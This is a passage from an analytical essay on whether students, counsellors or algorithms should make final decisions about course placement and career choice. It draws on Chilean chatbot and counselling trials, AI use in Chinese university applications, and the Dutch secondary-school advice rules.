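| Effect of people on first choices | +1.25 points, from 13% | Positive but not significant |
| Effect of chatbot on first choices | Smaller, not significant | Positive and significant |

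The later trial doesn't prove that Kai was better than human counsellors. The registered plan assigned 20,000 students to Kai but only 9,000 to human counsellors, so an effect was harder to detect in the human group. By the plan's calculation, the whole human group was just large enough to detect an effect of 1.25 points, the size found in the earlier trial. But the published comparison covers only students with a prior interest in teaching, who made up about 54% of the planned sample.

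CareerWise's *The future of career development is human-AI collaboration*, an article on a Canadian site for careers professionals, appears to confuse the two trials. It describes one Chilean trial in which a generative chatbot had no significant effect on enrolment, while human counsellors raised both first choices and enrolment. Those results come from the 2021–22 trial, in which the chatbot was scripted. The abstract of the 2026 paper reports effects on applications, not enrolment, and the generative chatbot did at least as well as the people on that measure. CareerWise uses the merged result to argue that AI supplies facts while humans remain better at judging fit, but neither trial tested that claim.

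However, students asked Kai and human counsellors different kinds of questions. *From human counselors to AI agents* (Ajzenman, del Toro Mijares and colleagues, 2025) presents an early analysis of the conversations in the later trial. Factual questions made up 62.6% of the questions students asked Kai, but only 25.8% of those they asked human counsellors. A student might ask Kai about a teacher's average salary, and ask a person, "Am I patient enough to teach?" This is the best support the Chilean trials offer for giving counsellors the final decision, since it suggests that students prefer to take questions about fit to a person.

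In the same analysis, however, about 35% of students began a conversation with Kai, compared with 28% for the human counsellors, although they sent Kai fewer messages (3.7 on average, against 5.9). Ajzenman and colleagues suggest that students who fear being judged on their grades may find a machine easier to approach. If that is right, students may tell a chatbot some of the facts missing from their files before they tell a counsellor.

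Both trials measured persuasion rather than the quality of the advice. Elige Educar wanted more applicants to teaching degrees, so a tutor who talked an unsuited student out of teaching would have counted as a failure. The people in both trials were also not much like the professionals the careers bodies have in mind. In the later trial, the researchers' text analysis scored the human counsellors substantially higher than Kai on empathy and motivation, but the counsellors did not produce a larger effect. Empathy may still improve advice, but counting applications to one profession can't show whether it does.

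### Help with a decision that stays with the student

A Costa Rican news report, *IA no reemplaza a los orientadores al elegir una carrera, concluye estudio* (Villegas, 2026), describes a smaller but broader study of students' decisions. Wenjing Yang, Yunhui Xie and Xin Wu compared generative AI with human counsellors over three weeks, among 183 Chinese university students. Their study, published in *Technology in Society*, found that AI was better at collecting and organising information about careers, while the counsellors were better at building students' confidence and helping them reflect before choosing.

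Data from 183 students over three weeks is limited evidence for the report's headline claim that AI does not replace counsellors. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of a good decision, because students can be confident and wrong. *Brief yet Effective* (Barrios-Fernández, Eluchans-Errázuriz and Ramírez-Espinoza, 2026) found that surveyed students in Chilean vocational high schools rated their understanding of higher education fairly highly even when their factual knowledge was poor.

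The researchers ran that survey for a trial that is much stronger evidence that counselling helps. They randomly assigned 26,853 final-year students in 229 schools to one of three groups. One group received an information package about funding, deadlines and the returns to different courses. Another received the package and four one-hour group sessions with counsellors the team recruited and trained. The control group received neither.

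Counselling raised enrolment in higher education by 7 percentage points, closing 44% of the gap between vocational and academic students. It also raised applications for financial aid by 9 points, and the share of students who enrolled and stayed for at least a year by 6.6 points. The package alone slightly improved students' knowledge but did not change what they went on to do.

Four hours with a person produced a gain that written information didn't. But the trial had no AI group, so it is unknown whether a chatbot could have produced some of the same gain. A chatbot offers more than an information package because it answers questions at any hour.

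*Scaling student support with conversational artificial intelligence* (Mata, Russell and Page, 2026) provides some evidence from a four-year randomised trial at California State University, Northridge. A chatbot called CSUNny texted students about matters such as course registration and financial aid. It matched their questions to a bank of approved answers and passed the rest to staff. Students completed more of their time-sensitive administrative tasks, but there was no detectable effect on their grades or on whether they stayed at university.

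Together, this result and the Chilean one are weak grounds for concluding that people change students' lives while chatbots only remind them to fill in forms. The two trials took place in different countries and measured different outcomes, and the Californian one did not include a group with extra human counselling. CSUNny was also not a generative system, and most of its later messages went to every student alike. In that respect it was more like the Chilean information package than a counsellor.

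More importantly, none of these trials gave a counsellor the final decision. In the Chilean trial, counsellors worked with choices students had already made. Before the trial, 90% of the vocational students planned to enter higher education within two years, and 86% planned to take the admission exam. Many lacked the knowledge and support to follow through, so the counsellors helped them do so and did not have to overrule anybody.

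The research therefore shows that contact with a trained person can help students, but not whether counsellors choose better than students or algorithms do. To find out, researchers would need to randomly assign students to three groups, with decisions made by counsellors in one, by the students themselves in another and by an algorithm in the third, and then compare the outcomes.

There are also reasons to doubt that counsellors would do well in such a test. Barrios-Fernández and colleagues cite Mulhern's (2023) finding that school counsellors affect what happens to students after high school about as much as teachers do. An effect of that kind means that some counsellors do much more for their students than others, although counsellors often quote such findings in support of their profession. Education Next's *Better School Counselors, Better Outcomes* notes that many American high-school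 counsellors receive little or no training in advising on college. A weak counsellor does more harm when students are bound by the counsellor's decision than when they are free to ignore the advice.

Teachers may be an even riskier choice. Hyman (2024), another study that Barrios-Fernández and colleagues discuss, examined a scheme that trained teachers to teach college planning. College enrolment rose among high-achieving students and fell among low-achieving ones. Some of the latter may have been right not to enrol, but well-meant guidance from a teacher evidently doesn't improve every student's prospects. Teachers' advice can also reflect a child's social background.

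### Too few counsellors

A practical objection to giving counsellors the final decision is that there aren't enough of them. The American School Counselor Association recommends one counsellor for every 250 students. EdSurge reports that the association's latest figures are 378 students per counsellor in Georgia, 573 in Michigan and 645 in Arizona. In Chile, only 46% of high schools employed a counsellor in 2024, and those counsellors had an average of 318 students each.

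If a quarter of an Arizona counsellor's 645 students are in their final year, giving each of them half an hour would take about 80 hours, or two working weeks. That is feasible, even for someone who also handles timetables and emotional crises. But Karen Álvarez, a counsellor at Costa Rica's education ministry whom Villegas interviewed, says half an hour is not enough to settle on a career, because the choice is a process. Giving each final-year student four hours would take about 645 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work.

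Group sessions make this manageable. In groups of ten, giving every student four hours would take the same counsellor about 65 hours, and the Chilean trial shows that four hours in a group can do a lot of good. But the case for giving her the final decision rests on her knowing things about a student that aren't in the file. She is unlikely to learn them in a group, since few students will tell nine classmates that they failed chemistry because their mother was ill.

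Another answer is to let software take over the routine work. One adviser Robertson interviewed said that AI "deals with the grunt work" and leaves staff free for complicated cases. The Northridge trial partly supports this, since its chatbot was good at reminders. But the chatbot also created work for staff, who wrote an average of 78 message campaigns a year and answered the questions it couldn't. Messages aimed at particular students required several offices to share data, and they fell from about 36% of campaigns in the first year to 6% in the last.

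All4Ed's *The Power of One* (2026), a paper from an American education advocacy group, warns that rushing to solve the counsellor shortage with AI will sacrifice the human connection that makes guidance effective. That fear is reasonable for schools that might cut counselling posts, but less relevant where students have no counsellor to lose. Before 2020, for example, Elige Educar's tutors reached only about 2,400 of the roughly 40,000 Chilean students a year who were interested in hearing about teaching degrees.

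If counsellors' time is scarce, schools should use it where it does the most good. In the Chilean counselling trial, enrolment rose by 11 to 12 percentage points among students whose parents had less education or lower expectations for them, and by 3 to 6 points among the others. If a counsellor had to decide every placement, she would spend much of her time approving undisputed ones and have less time for students who get little help at home.

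## The case for leaving the final decision to the student

Those who would leave the final decision to the student argue that the person who lives with a choice should make it. A student who trains as a nurse, for example, will have to work the night shifts and repay the loan. By then, her counsellor and college will be working with other students.

People who would leave the final decision to the student argue that she usually knows better than anyone else how much she would mind failing, which work interests her and what she owes her family. They also argue that she has a right to run her own life, even if someone else could choose better for her. Evidence that students choose badly weakens the first argument much more than the second, since adults don't lose the right to choose a job by choosing one badly.

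Students already make the final decision in career guidance, so leaving it to them would keep the existing arrangement. Letting them decide their course placement would take that decision away from the college. The college could still tell a student that its formula recommends the remedial course, but she could enrol in the college-level one if she preferred.

### Who sets the cost of failure

The student discussed earlier, who has a 0.58 chance of passing advanced mathematics, should enrol unless failing would be more than about 1.4 times as bad for her as passing is good. The algorithm estimates her chance of passing, but someone has to judge how bad failing would be relative to how good passing would be, and whoever does so makes the decision. A college that requires at least a 0.60 chance of passing has already chosen a ratio that keeps her out. A counsellor who thinks failing would be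 twice as bad as passing is good would keep her out too. But if she knows that her scholarship is safe and that she could retake the course in the summer, failing would be less bad for her than they assume, and she should enrol.

If a college asked each student for her own ratio and used it in the formula, it would in practice give her the final decision. A student who wants the course and understands the formula can say that failing would do her little harm, and nobody can check whether she means it. The questions might still help her think the decision through.

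Her authority covers the ratio, not the prediction. Feeling sure that she will pass is a poor reason to replace 0.58 with 0.80, unless she knows something relevant that isn't in her record. The ratio matters most when the prediction is near 0.5. At 0.95, she should stay out only if failing would be more than 19 times as bad as passing would be good. At 0.10, she should enrol only if passing would be more than nine times as good as failing would be bad. Few students have stakes that lopsided, so when a reliable prediction is near 0 or 1, her values will rarely change the decision.

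Choosing a career involves more considerations, and fewer of them are recorded. Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zoellner ran a choice experiment with more than 7,000 Swiss adolescents aged about 15 to find out how they value working with generative AI and how automation risk and the chance of further training affect their preferences. A school record contains a student's maths grades, but it doesn't show these preferences or that she wants to stay near a grandmother who needs her. She could tell a counsellor about her grandmother, but the counsellor has no special knowledge of how much that should count.

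### Students too young to bind themselves

Schools make some of the most important decisions about students while they are still children. In a 1980 essay, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that a child has a "right to an open future". He held that adults must keep some rights, such as the right to choose one's own religion or work, in trust for a child until she is old enough to use them, because others can violate them before then. An infant can't walk yet, but someone who cut off her legs would violate her right to walk later.

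A later article, *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001), points out that Feinberg's trustee protects the child's rights partly against the child herself. By this argument, if a 13-year-old wants to drop mathematics, her school has a reason to refuse, since she would be closing off engineering before she could judge what she was giving up. Parents, teachers and algorithms have the same reason not to put her in a track with no route to university. On this view, nobody should make an irrevocable choice for her yet, and whoever decides should prefer options she can later undo.

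Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (2014), argues that Feinberg's reasoning doesn't establish such a right. The argument seems to run as follows:

1. Adults have a right to make certain choices for themselves.
2. A child will have that right when she grows up.
3. So nobody may make those choices for her now.

Millum replies that respecting people's autonomy means respecting what they decide now, and that a small child isn't yet autonomous. If a man agrees today to lend his pen, the borrower may take it, even if the man refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow.

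Taken literally, the right would also demand too much. Feinberg wrote of sending children into adulthood with "as many open opportunities as possible", but every school timetable closes some options. Millum imagines a mother who takes a job in another city and moves her son to an adequate school that has no music lessons and teaches one fewer language. She has closed some of his options, but it is hard to believe that she has violated his rights.

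Millum finds it more plausible that children are owed a reasonable range of options, but deciding which options belong in that range requires other arguments. So the phrase "open future" can't settle the age at which a school may start tracking. It is still a useful warning about placements that are hard to reverse, because almost anyone would want to protect access to further study.

Millum also thinks that older children who can reason for themselves deserve some respect for what they want now. That respect is a better reason to let a 16-year-old choose between two apprenticeships than a guess about what she will want as an adult. International law combines similar ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which most countries have ratified but the United States has not, makes a child's best interests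 a primary consideration. The convention also gives children a right to express their views and have adults take them seriously, in line with their age and maturity, but this is not a right to decide.

Teachers have similar worries about software that draws conclusions too early. For *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 educators in one Midwestern American city about generative AI for career exploration. The educators liked using it to show students more possibilities, but resisted guidance that gave developing interests too much weight too soon. They wanted to control when the software draws conclusions about a student from her activity and how long it keeps those conclusions. Without that control, a 12-year-old who enjoys one robotics project may keep getting engineering suggestions for years.

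How much control children should have also depends on what they would be controlling. In *Mind the Trust Gap* (Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues, 2026), 16 school students and 15 teachers in Germany reacted to storyboards of AI-based learning software. The storyboards covered who chooses the tasks, who decides when a student gets help, what data the software receives and who works with whom. The two groups differed over data sharing, the social and emotional side of learning, and how far to trust AI. Their preferences also depended heavily on how teachers and students already got on.

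The study was small and did not concern careers, but it gives schools a reason to ask students how much control they want rather than rely on teachers' impressions. A student might reasonably want a say over who sees her data without wanting to pick every exercise. Nagashima and colleagues also cite earlier research in which students wanted to choose their own work partners, while teachers worried that friends would chat instead of working.

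### Avoidable mistakes

Students who are old enough to decide still make mistakes that an adviser, or even simple software, could prevent. Some of the best evidence comes from Chile's central admissions system. Researchers can use its records to compare the programmes students ranked with those that would have admitted them.

In *College Application Mistakes and the Design of Information Policies at Scale*, Larroucau, Rios and colleagues (2026) surveyed applicants who still had room on their lists. About 40% of them had not put their favourite programme first, and most of those had left it out. Often this made no difference because they had no chance of getting in, but at least 11% of them had a real chance. About 28% of applicants had omitted a programme that they would have preferred to no place, and at least 4% of those ran an avoidable risk of ending up without a place.

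The main cause was that students misjudged their chances of admission. Pessimistic students left out their favourites, and optimistic ones left out safe options. Students from public schools and those with lower test scores misjudged their chances more. Many students also knew little about the programmes they had chosen. More than 37% said they had little or no information about expected earnings for the lowest-ranked programme on their list.

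In the 2022 admissions round, the researchers tested a remedy with Chile's education ministry. They built a personal web page for each student who applied in the first two days of the five-day application period. The ministry emailed the links, and students could revise their lists until the deadline. Chance determined which of four versions a student received:

- general facts about the programmes on her list, such as fees and length
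- the same facts, plus recent admission scores for each programme shown next to her own score
- all of the above, plus alerts, such as a red warning if her chance at a programme was below 1%, or advice to add safer choices if her whole list left her at risk of getting no place
- the general facts, plus four recommended fields of study with their wages and employment rates

Only the version with alerts produced clear gains in admission. For students who opened their page, the table compares this version with the two that gave no information about chances of admission.

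| Outcome | No information on chances | With alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Got a place, when the original list would have led to none | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| Got a higher-ranked programme than the original list would have led to | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Gained in either way and was still in that programme two years later | 2.1% | 2.8% |

The increases in the first two rows are the relative increases of 44% and 20% that Larroucau and colleagues report in their summary. The absolute gains were about 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points. Only 28.5% of the students who received the email opened their page. After the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes, the evidence was borderline for the first two gains and strong for the third.

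The ministry introduced the pages nationally in 2023, and the results strengthen the case. To measure the effect, the team sent WhatsApp reminders to a random group of students. Among students who opened the page because of a reminder and whose original list would have left them without a place, the chance of getting one rose by about 3.5 percentage points. Among comparable students who received no reminder, 6% got a place. These estimates held up after the same statistical correction. One of the researchers, Christopher Neilson, runs a company with ministry contracts, as the paper discloses.

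The experiment supports giving students better advice while leaving the decision with them. The researchers count a list as a mistake only if another list would have served the student's own preferences better, given her real chances. The alerts improved her estimate of those chances, and she then revised the list herself. An official writing her list for her could have used the same estimates, but would have had to guess her preferences.

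About 96% of students who saw the alerts, and whose original lists would have left them without a place, still ended up without one, while about 20% of the system's 147,056 seats stayed empty. This could support stronger intervention, since an official with the power to assign students might have filled some of those seats, but not necessarily with students who wanted them. Some applicants may have preferred a university outside the central system or another attempt the following year. Since most students never opened the page, the obvious next step is a more effective reminder. The Chilean counselling trial also raised enrolment without overruling anyone.

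### Places that not everyone can have

A student can't have the final decision about admission when a programme has more applicants than seats. Chile divides the decision in these cases. Students rank the programmes, each programme ranks its applicants by a published weighting of grades and exam scores, and an algorithm uses both rankings to fill the seats. A student whose score is too low can't overrule the result, but the algorithm never sends her to a programme she didn't list.

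Scarcity therefore entitles an institution to choose among applicants, but not to choose for an applicant among the places she could have. Many places aren't scarce, and 55% of the 1,993 programmes in the Chilean system still had seats at the end of the process. The New York colleges weren't rationing seats either, so a college there would need a different reason to keep out a student with a 0.58 chance, such as the teaching time and public money that failed courses use up. That concern is legitimate, but the college could address it by limiting how often a student may retake a course.

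Because places are scarce, it is also risky for everyone to follow the same advice. Larroucau and colleagues simulated giving the alerts to all early applicants and found a gain of about 0.5 points among students who would otherwise have had no place, less than half the gain in the experiment. They attribute the difference to competition for the same places. This competition was limited partly because students reacted differently to the alerts. Those who benefited from information about their chances went to 910 different programmes, and the median programme took only one of them.

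An AI adviser that recommends specific programmes could lead more students to apply to the same ones. In CNA's *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026), Xu Qicheng, a teacher in China's Anhui province, warns that AI tools may give students with similar scores nearly identical recommendations. If many of them follow these recommendations, more will miss out on a place. Students who adjust the recommendations to their own interests and family ties would apply to a wider range of programmes.

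### Influence without authority

A student can formally have the final decision while an adviser makes it in practice. The adviser might list one course first and omit another, fill in the application so that doing nothing accepts the suggestion, or simply argue well. Presentation made a difference in the Chilean experiment. Students who saw only past admission scores revised their lists about as often as those who also saw alerts, but results for the scores-only group did not clearly improve.

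Chatbots now have this kind of influence on a very large scale in China, where students choose from thousands of programmes at hundreds of institutions after the national university entrance exam, the gaokao. *How AI is changing the way China's students select a university degree* (He Huifeng, 2026) describes Zhang Qi, a ride-hailing driver in Guangzhou who could not afford an education consultant for his son. He consulted several chatbots instead and called them a "new free adviser". The family had known only about universities near home, but the chatbots listed courses across the country that the son's score could get him into. The son may now be able to study in Shenzhen, as he had hoped.

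In this case AI gave a student more options. But his father consulted the chatbots, so the student's choice may reflect his father's questions as well as the chatbots' answers.

Xinhua's *AI supports China's gaokao season, but comes with caveats* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people used Baidu's application assistant on a single day in June 2025. According to iiMedia Research figures cited in Global Times' *AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (2026), 78.4% of candidates have used AI to look for universities or draw up an application plan, and more than 60% of parents treat its recommendations as a key reference. iiMedia also expected over 92 million users in 2026. Only 12.9 million people registered for the exam, so the forecast must include many relatives or count some people more than once.

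Families can use AI heavily without obeying its recommendations. One mother told Global Times that she found AI useful but would also listen to teachers and, above all, to her child. But Chen Zhiwen, who sits on an expert advisory committee of the education ministry, complains that many parents and children are unwilling to think critically and rely too much on AI, CNA reports. He advises parents to discuss the options with their children and then let the children decide.

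American surveys also find that AI affects which options students consider. EAB's *Nearly Half of High School Students Now Use AI in College Search* (2026) reports that 46% of more than 5,000 students surveyed in late 2025 used AI to look for a college, up from 26% that spring, and 18% had dropped a college because of what AI told them. *Teens Are Using AI to Research Colleges. Is That a Good Thing?* (Prothero, 2026) adds that a quarter had ruled out a major after research with AI, while 17% were considering a new one. Nearly half had discovered a college they hadn't known about.

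Parents also use AI to evaluate colleges. In EAB's *More than Half of Parents Use AI to Research Colleges* (2026), 57% of 2,515 parents had done so. But only 11% of parents in the same survey named AI tools among the most helpful sources, compared with 53% who named colleges' in-person events, as Walsh (2026) reports in *AI Gains Ground as a College-Search Tool for Parents*. This gives reason to doubt the claim by EAB, a company that advises colleges on recruitment, that AI is a "gatekeeper".

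Such surveys can't show whether AI led students to choose differently from how they would have chosen anyway, or whether the change was for the better. A student who drops a college after learning its true cost has made a better-informed decision. But if she drops it because a chatbot invented a fee, she may never find out, since she has no further reason to look at that college. Some survey questions are also ambiguous. *How AI is influencing students' university decisions* (Seith, 2026) reports that AI has influenced nearly a quarter of international school students' decisions about university, but also that students fear AI will make some degrees useless. A student who avoids a translation degree because she expects machines to do the work has been influenced by AI without taking its advice.

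Experiments are better at isolating the effect of advice, but their results so far are mixed. The Chilean chatbot Kai shifted some students' applications towards teaching. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues in which people reflected on their careers over four days, either by talking to an AI system built on GPT-4o or by writing in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans. That could harm someone with a well-founded plan but help someone who had settled on one too early.

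*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found no such effect on what people did. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot and others with a person. Participants preferred the chatbot's advice, but neither kind of conversation changed how much they gave. Giving away part of a prize is a much simpler decision than choosing a degree, so the result is only weak reassurance.

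Wang's (2026) *Experimental Study on the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* tests job preferences more directly. In a small experiment at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus in March 2026, 93 students played a job seeker and rated six jobs, three that matched the job seeker's skills and three that matched the job seeker's hobbies. One group also saw advice written by the AI model DeepSeek, which pointed out where the hobby-related jobs were a poor match. Wang expected this group to rate the skill-matched jobs higher. The trial's registration lists no published results.

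Even if the results confirm Wang's prediction, they won't show that the advice improved anyone's decision. The participants were rating jobs for an imaginary person, and the AI advice helped to validate which jobs counted as skill-matched. Whether to put skill ahead of interest is also a question that the argument from autonomy leaves to the student.

Giving the final decision to a counsellor would take away the student's power to refuse without removing the adviser's influence, because the counsellor may read the same ranked list and be just as prone to automation bias. Restricting how advisers may influence the student would help more. Millum notes that adults have no general right to have their preferences left alone, though some ways of changing them, such as manipulation, are wrong. If an adviser warns a student that her list is risky, she can check the reason, but if a tool puts a sponsor's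 degree first without telling her, she doesn't know there is anything to check. She would also find it hard to detect bias if a chatbot's advice varied with a student's sex or origin, because she sees only her own conversation.

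## Shared control, and whether human review improves the result

Under a widely recommended compromise, the algorithm makes a recommendation and a person confirms or overrides it. Kandikatla and Radeljić apply this approach to study recommendations. The algorithm would treat ordinary cases consistently, and the counsellor would notice when, for example, a student's grades fell because her mother was ill. But the compromise improves on the algorithm alone only if people override it mostly when it is wrong.

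The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is for a counsellor to improve the result by overriding it. Suppose an algorithm picks the right one of two courses for 70 students out of 100, and a counsellor overrides it for 20 of the 100. If she chose those 20 at random, the algorithm would, on average, have been right about 14 of them. She would spoil 14 placements and correct 6, and the number of correct placements would fall from 70 to 62. To break even, she has to find 10 mistakes in 20 overrides, although the algorithm makes only 30 in 100. If the algorithm is right for 90 students, she still needs 10 in 20, but only one placement in ten is a mistake, so she must be five times as good as chance at spotting them.

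This calculation assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. If wrongly holding a student back does twice as much harm as wrongly moving her up, overrides that move students up are worthwhile when more than a third of them are right, but those that move students down must be right more than two thirds of the time. It can therefore make sense to allow corrections in only one direction. The Netherlands does this for 12-year-olds, and since 2014 it has twice changed who makes the final decision.

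### Three Dutch rules

Dutch pupils go from primary school into one of several tracks. Starting with the most practical, these are practical education, vmbo (pre-vocational education, which has several levels), havo (which leads to higher professional education) and vwo (which leads to university). The primary school gives each pupil an "advice" naming one track or two neighbouring ones. First the teacher issues a preliminary advice. Then the pupil takes a national test in language and arithmetic, and a scoring rule converts the result into a second advice. The rule is an algorithm in the broad sense, but not an AI system.

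The final advice works more like a placement than like guidance. According to the official monitor, *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026), secondary schools put about 80% of pupils in a first-year class that matches the advice, about 2% in a higher one and about 2% in a lower one. Most of the rest start in mixed classes where the records don't show a clear level.

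| Period | If the test result is higher than the teacher's advice | If it is lower |
|---|---|---|
| Until 2013–14 | The test decides | The test decides |
| 2014–15 to 2022–23 | The school must reconsider, and may raise its advice | The teacher's advice stands |
| Since 2023–24 | The school must raise its advice, unless that is not in the pupil's interest | The teacher's advice stands |

Under the current rule, a school that refuses to raise a pupil's advice has to give its reasons. It may also raise the advice only part of the way. For example, a pupil with vmbo/havo advice whose test result points to havo/vwo could end up with havo advice.

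### What the new default changed

Under both rules since 2014, a school could keep its advice when a pupil's test result was higher. In 2023 the government changed what happens if the school does nothing, and who has to justify themselves. Metro's *CBS* (2026), a news report on figures from Statistics Netherlands, reports that in 2022–23 schools raised the advice of 29% of pupils whose test result was higher than their advice. For the same group, Vreeken and colleagues report 76% the following year and 71% in 2024–25. Among all pupils, the share whose final advice was higher than their preliminary advice rose from about 10% to 24%, then fell to 20%.

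Before the change, schools rejected a higher test result in about seven cases out of ten, and afterwards in about one in four. Teachers can't have become that much better or worse at judging children in a single year, so if refusals mostly reflected real errors in the test, the rate should have stayed about the same. Schools were therefore rejecting too many results before, are accepting too many now, or both.

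In the first year of the new rule, 58% of schools raised the advice for all or a large majority of their eligible pupils, compared with 8% to 9% earlier. The figure fell to 50% in the second year, which Vreeken and colleagues interpret as revision becoming less automatic. These figures do not establish that schools simply approve the test result. The average school has only seven or eight eligible pupils a year, so a school that raised the advice for all of them may well have discussed each child. Only 29 schools with five or more eligible pupils over the two years raised the advice for none of them.

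Schools also respond to the size of the disagreement, which suggests that they look at individual cases. When a pupil already had a recommendation for two neighbouring levels below havo/vwo and the test put her a whole category higher, schools raised the recommendation in at least 88% of cases. Some of the disagreement between teachers and the test is a product of the categories. Schools can choose from ten recommendations but the test has only six, and all of the test's except vwo cover two levels. A pupil whose teacher recommends havo can therefore never get a matching test result. She will get either vmbo/havo or havo/vwo, and if she gets havo/vwo, she counts under the rule as having done better than expected. Among pupils recommended for the lowest vmbo level, 93% do "better" than their recommendation.

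The meaning of "higher" also depends on the categories. The table shows the final advice that pupils in mainstream primary schools received in the last year of the old rule and the second year of the new one.

| Final advice | 2022–23 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical education | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| One vmbo level | 29.4% | 19.8% |
| Two vmbo levels | 10.1% | 14.9% |
| vmbo/havo | 11.2% | 15.6% |
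| havo | 16.1% | 12.2% |
| havo/vwo | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| vwo | 20.2% | 20.2% |

The share of pupils advised for two levels rose from a third to nearly half, while the share given the most academic advice did not change. So in many cases the rule has widened the primary school's advice rather than replaced it, and secondary school teachers choose between the two levels after they have taught the pupil. People who argue about whether the primary teacher or the test has the last word tend to overlook this. Advising a 12-year-old for havo/vwo postpones part of the decision, which should reassure people who worry about irrevocable choices in childhood.

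The share of eligible pupils has also fallen, from 37% in 2020–21 to about 28%. Vreeken and colleagues take this as a sign that teachers underestimate fewer pupils, but lower test results could also explain it. The share of pupils whose test pointed to havo/vwo or vwo fell over those years, from 37.5% to 32%. If pupils do worse on the test, fewer of them will score above their teacher's advice, even if teachers haven't improved.

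### Where schools refuse

Schools in the least urban areas refused to raise the advice of 37% of eligible pupils, compared with 17% in the most urban areas. Different mixes of preliminary advice could explain part of the gap. But the test seems unlikely to overrate rural pupils more than twice as often as urban pupils, so some of the refusals probably come from local custom rather than from schools correcting the test. Rural pupils were eligible more often, and about 20% of pupils in each type of area ended up with higher final advice.

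Family background also makes a difference. The monitor sorts pupils by what it calls socio-economic status, an official estimate of how far their home circumstances hold them back. The estimate uses factors such as their parents' education, origin and debts.

| Socio-economic status | Test result higher than the advice | Advice raised, among those pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 38% | 75% |
| Middle | 28% | 69% |
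| High | 14% | 80% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the share of all pupils who end up with a higher advice, which is roughly 28%, 19% and 11%. Disadvantaged pupils therefore gain most often from the rule. But the first column exaggerates how much teachers underrate these pupils, because many of them have an advice for the lower vmbo levels, where nearly everyone beats the advice, while many advantaged pupils already have a vwo advice and can't go higher. Among pupils with a preliminary advice for havo/vwo, 14% of both the low and the high group did better on the test than their advice.

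The second column gives more reason to doubt that schools override wisely. Among pupils who did better than expected, those from advantaged homes are the most likely to get the higher advice, particularly for the more academic tracks. This may be because ambitious parents press harder, but the monitor doesn't test that explanation.

Teachers' first judgements also contain errors that teachers are unlikely to notice. Metro's *Nieuw onderzoek* (2026) describes research at Erasmus University Rotterdam which found that, among pupils with equal test scores, those who ranked about three places higher in class were about 2.5% more likely to be recommended for vwo. Teachers find it easier to compare children with their classmates than to judge their ability in absolute terms, so the same child looks weaker in a strong class. The effect was larger among experienced teachers and did most harm to pupils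 from poorer and minority backgrounds. A national test can correct this error because its scores don't depend on a pupil's classmates, but it can't correct errors about home life or motivation, which it doesn't measure.

### How the pupils fared later

The monitor's main accuracy figure is that 71% to 72% of pupils are at the level of their final advice three years later. This doesn't show the effect of the new rule, because the most recent pupils it covers took the test in 2022–23, when raising the advice was still optional. Vreeken and colleagues also now count a pupil advised havo/vwo as being at the right level if she is in either track. That is reasonable, but advice naming two tracks is easier to get right than advice naming one. As schools give more two-track advice, the figure could rise without anyone judging pupils better.

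Better evidence comes from 2020, when the pandemic closed the schools, the government cancelled the test, and the teachers' preliminary advice became final. The share of pupils advised to enter havo or above dropped to 45.5%, from 48.4% the year before, and recovered to 48.8% when the test returned. Three years later, a relatively large number of the 2020 pupils were in a higher track than their teachers had advised. The pandemic also disrupted their schooling in other ways, but these results are what one would expect if even the weaker, optional rule had been helping pupils whom teachers had placed too low.

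*Doorstroom na een bijgesteld schooladvies* (2024), by Kolbe and van Onna, followed pupils whose advice schools had raised under the optional rule. Its sample was 80,510 pupils who took the test between 2015 and 2021. About 40% scored above the level of their advice, but schools raised the advice of only 11% of the sample, and only 7% started at the higher level. The results below come from the three oldest groups, who had been at secondary school long enough for their progress to be followed.

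| Pupils who did better on the test than their advice | Moved down by the third year | Moved up by the third year |
|---|---|---|
| Started at the raised level | Nearly 1 in 5 | Less often than the others |
| Did not start at a raised level | About 1 in 33 | 35% to 50% |

Critics of the test can point out that pupils whose advice was raised were about six times as likely to have to move down. But the second row supports its defenders, because secondary schools later moved up more than a third of the pupils who had stayed at the lower level despite their test result. Pupils who started at the raised level were also more likely to stay where they had started, and hardly any more likely to repeat a year.

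I would put more weight on the second row, but neither row is conclusive, because the schools chose whose advice to raise. In the oldest group they did so for only 3% of eligible pupils, presumably those they were most confident about. The compulsory rule also applies to pupils whom teachers doubt, and more of them may have to move down. Some pupils who stayed in the lower track would have coped with the higher one, but because of the selective-labels problem, nobody can say how many. Cito, which published the study, also provides the most widely used test.

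By the threshold from decision theory, if four out of five pupils who start at the raised level can stay there, raising an advice is worthwhile unless having to move down is more than four times as bad as staying up is good. If the compulsory rule reduced that share to 60%, raising an advice would stop being worthwhile once moving down was more than 1.5 times as bad. Even this calculation makes the rule look somewhat better than it is, because a capable pupil who starts in the lower track may still move up later, and so gains less from starting higher.

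### The charge of over-advising

Critics of the Dutch rule say it sends children to tracks too hard for them. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), the record of a debate in the lower house of parliament, Soepboer, then a member for the party NSC, complained that a school follows a pupil for eight years and must then defer to a single test of reading, spelling and arithmetic. A child may be unwell on the day, and the test measures neither writing nor speaking. He wanted to keep the test as a check but give more weight to the professionals' judgement.

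Schools for practical education have seen some of the results. Nicole Teeuwen, who chairs the council for practical education, told NOS in *Hogere schooladviezen na nieuwe doorstroomtoets, basisscholen kritisch* that many children now arrive at these schools from vmbo, disappointed and feeling that they have failed. By June 2026, vmbo schools were also reporting many pupils moving down, heavier workloads and more sick leave among staff.

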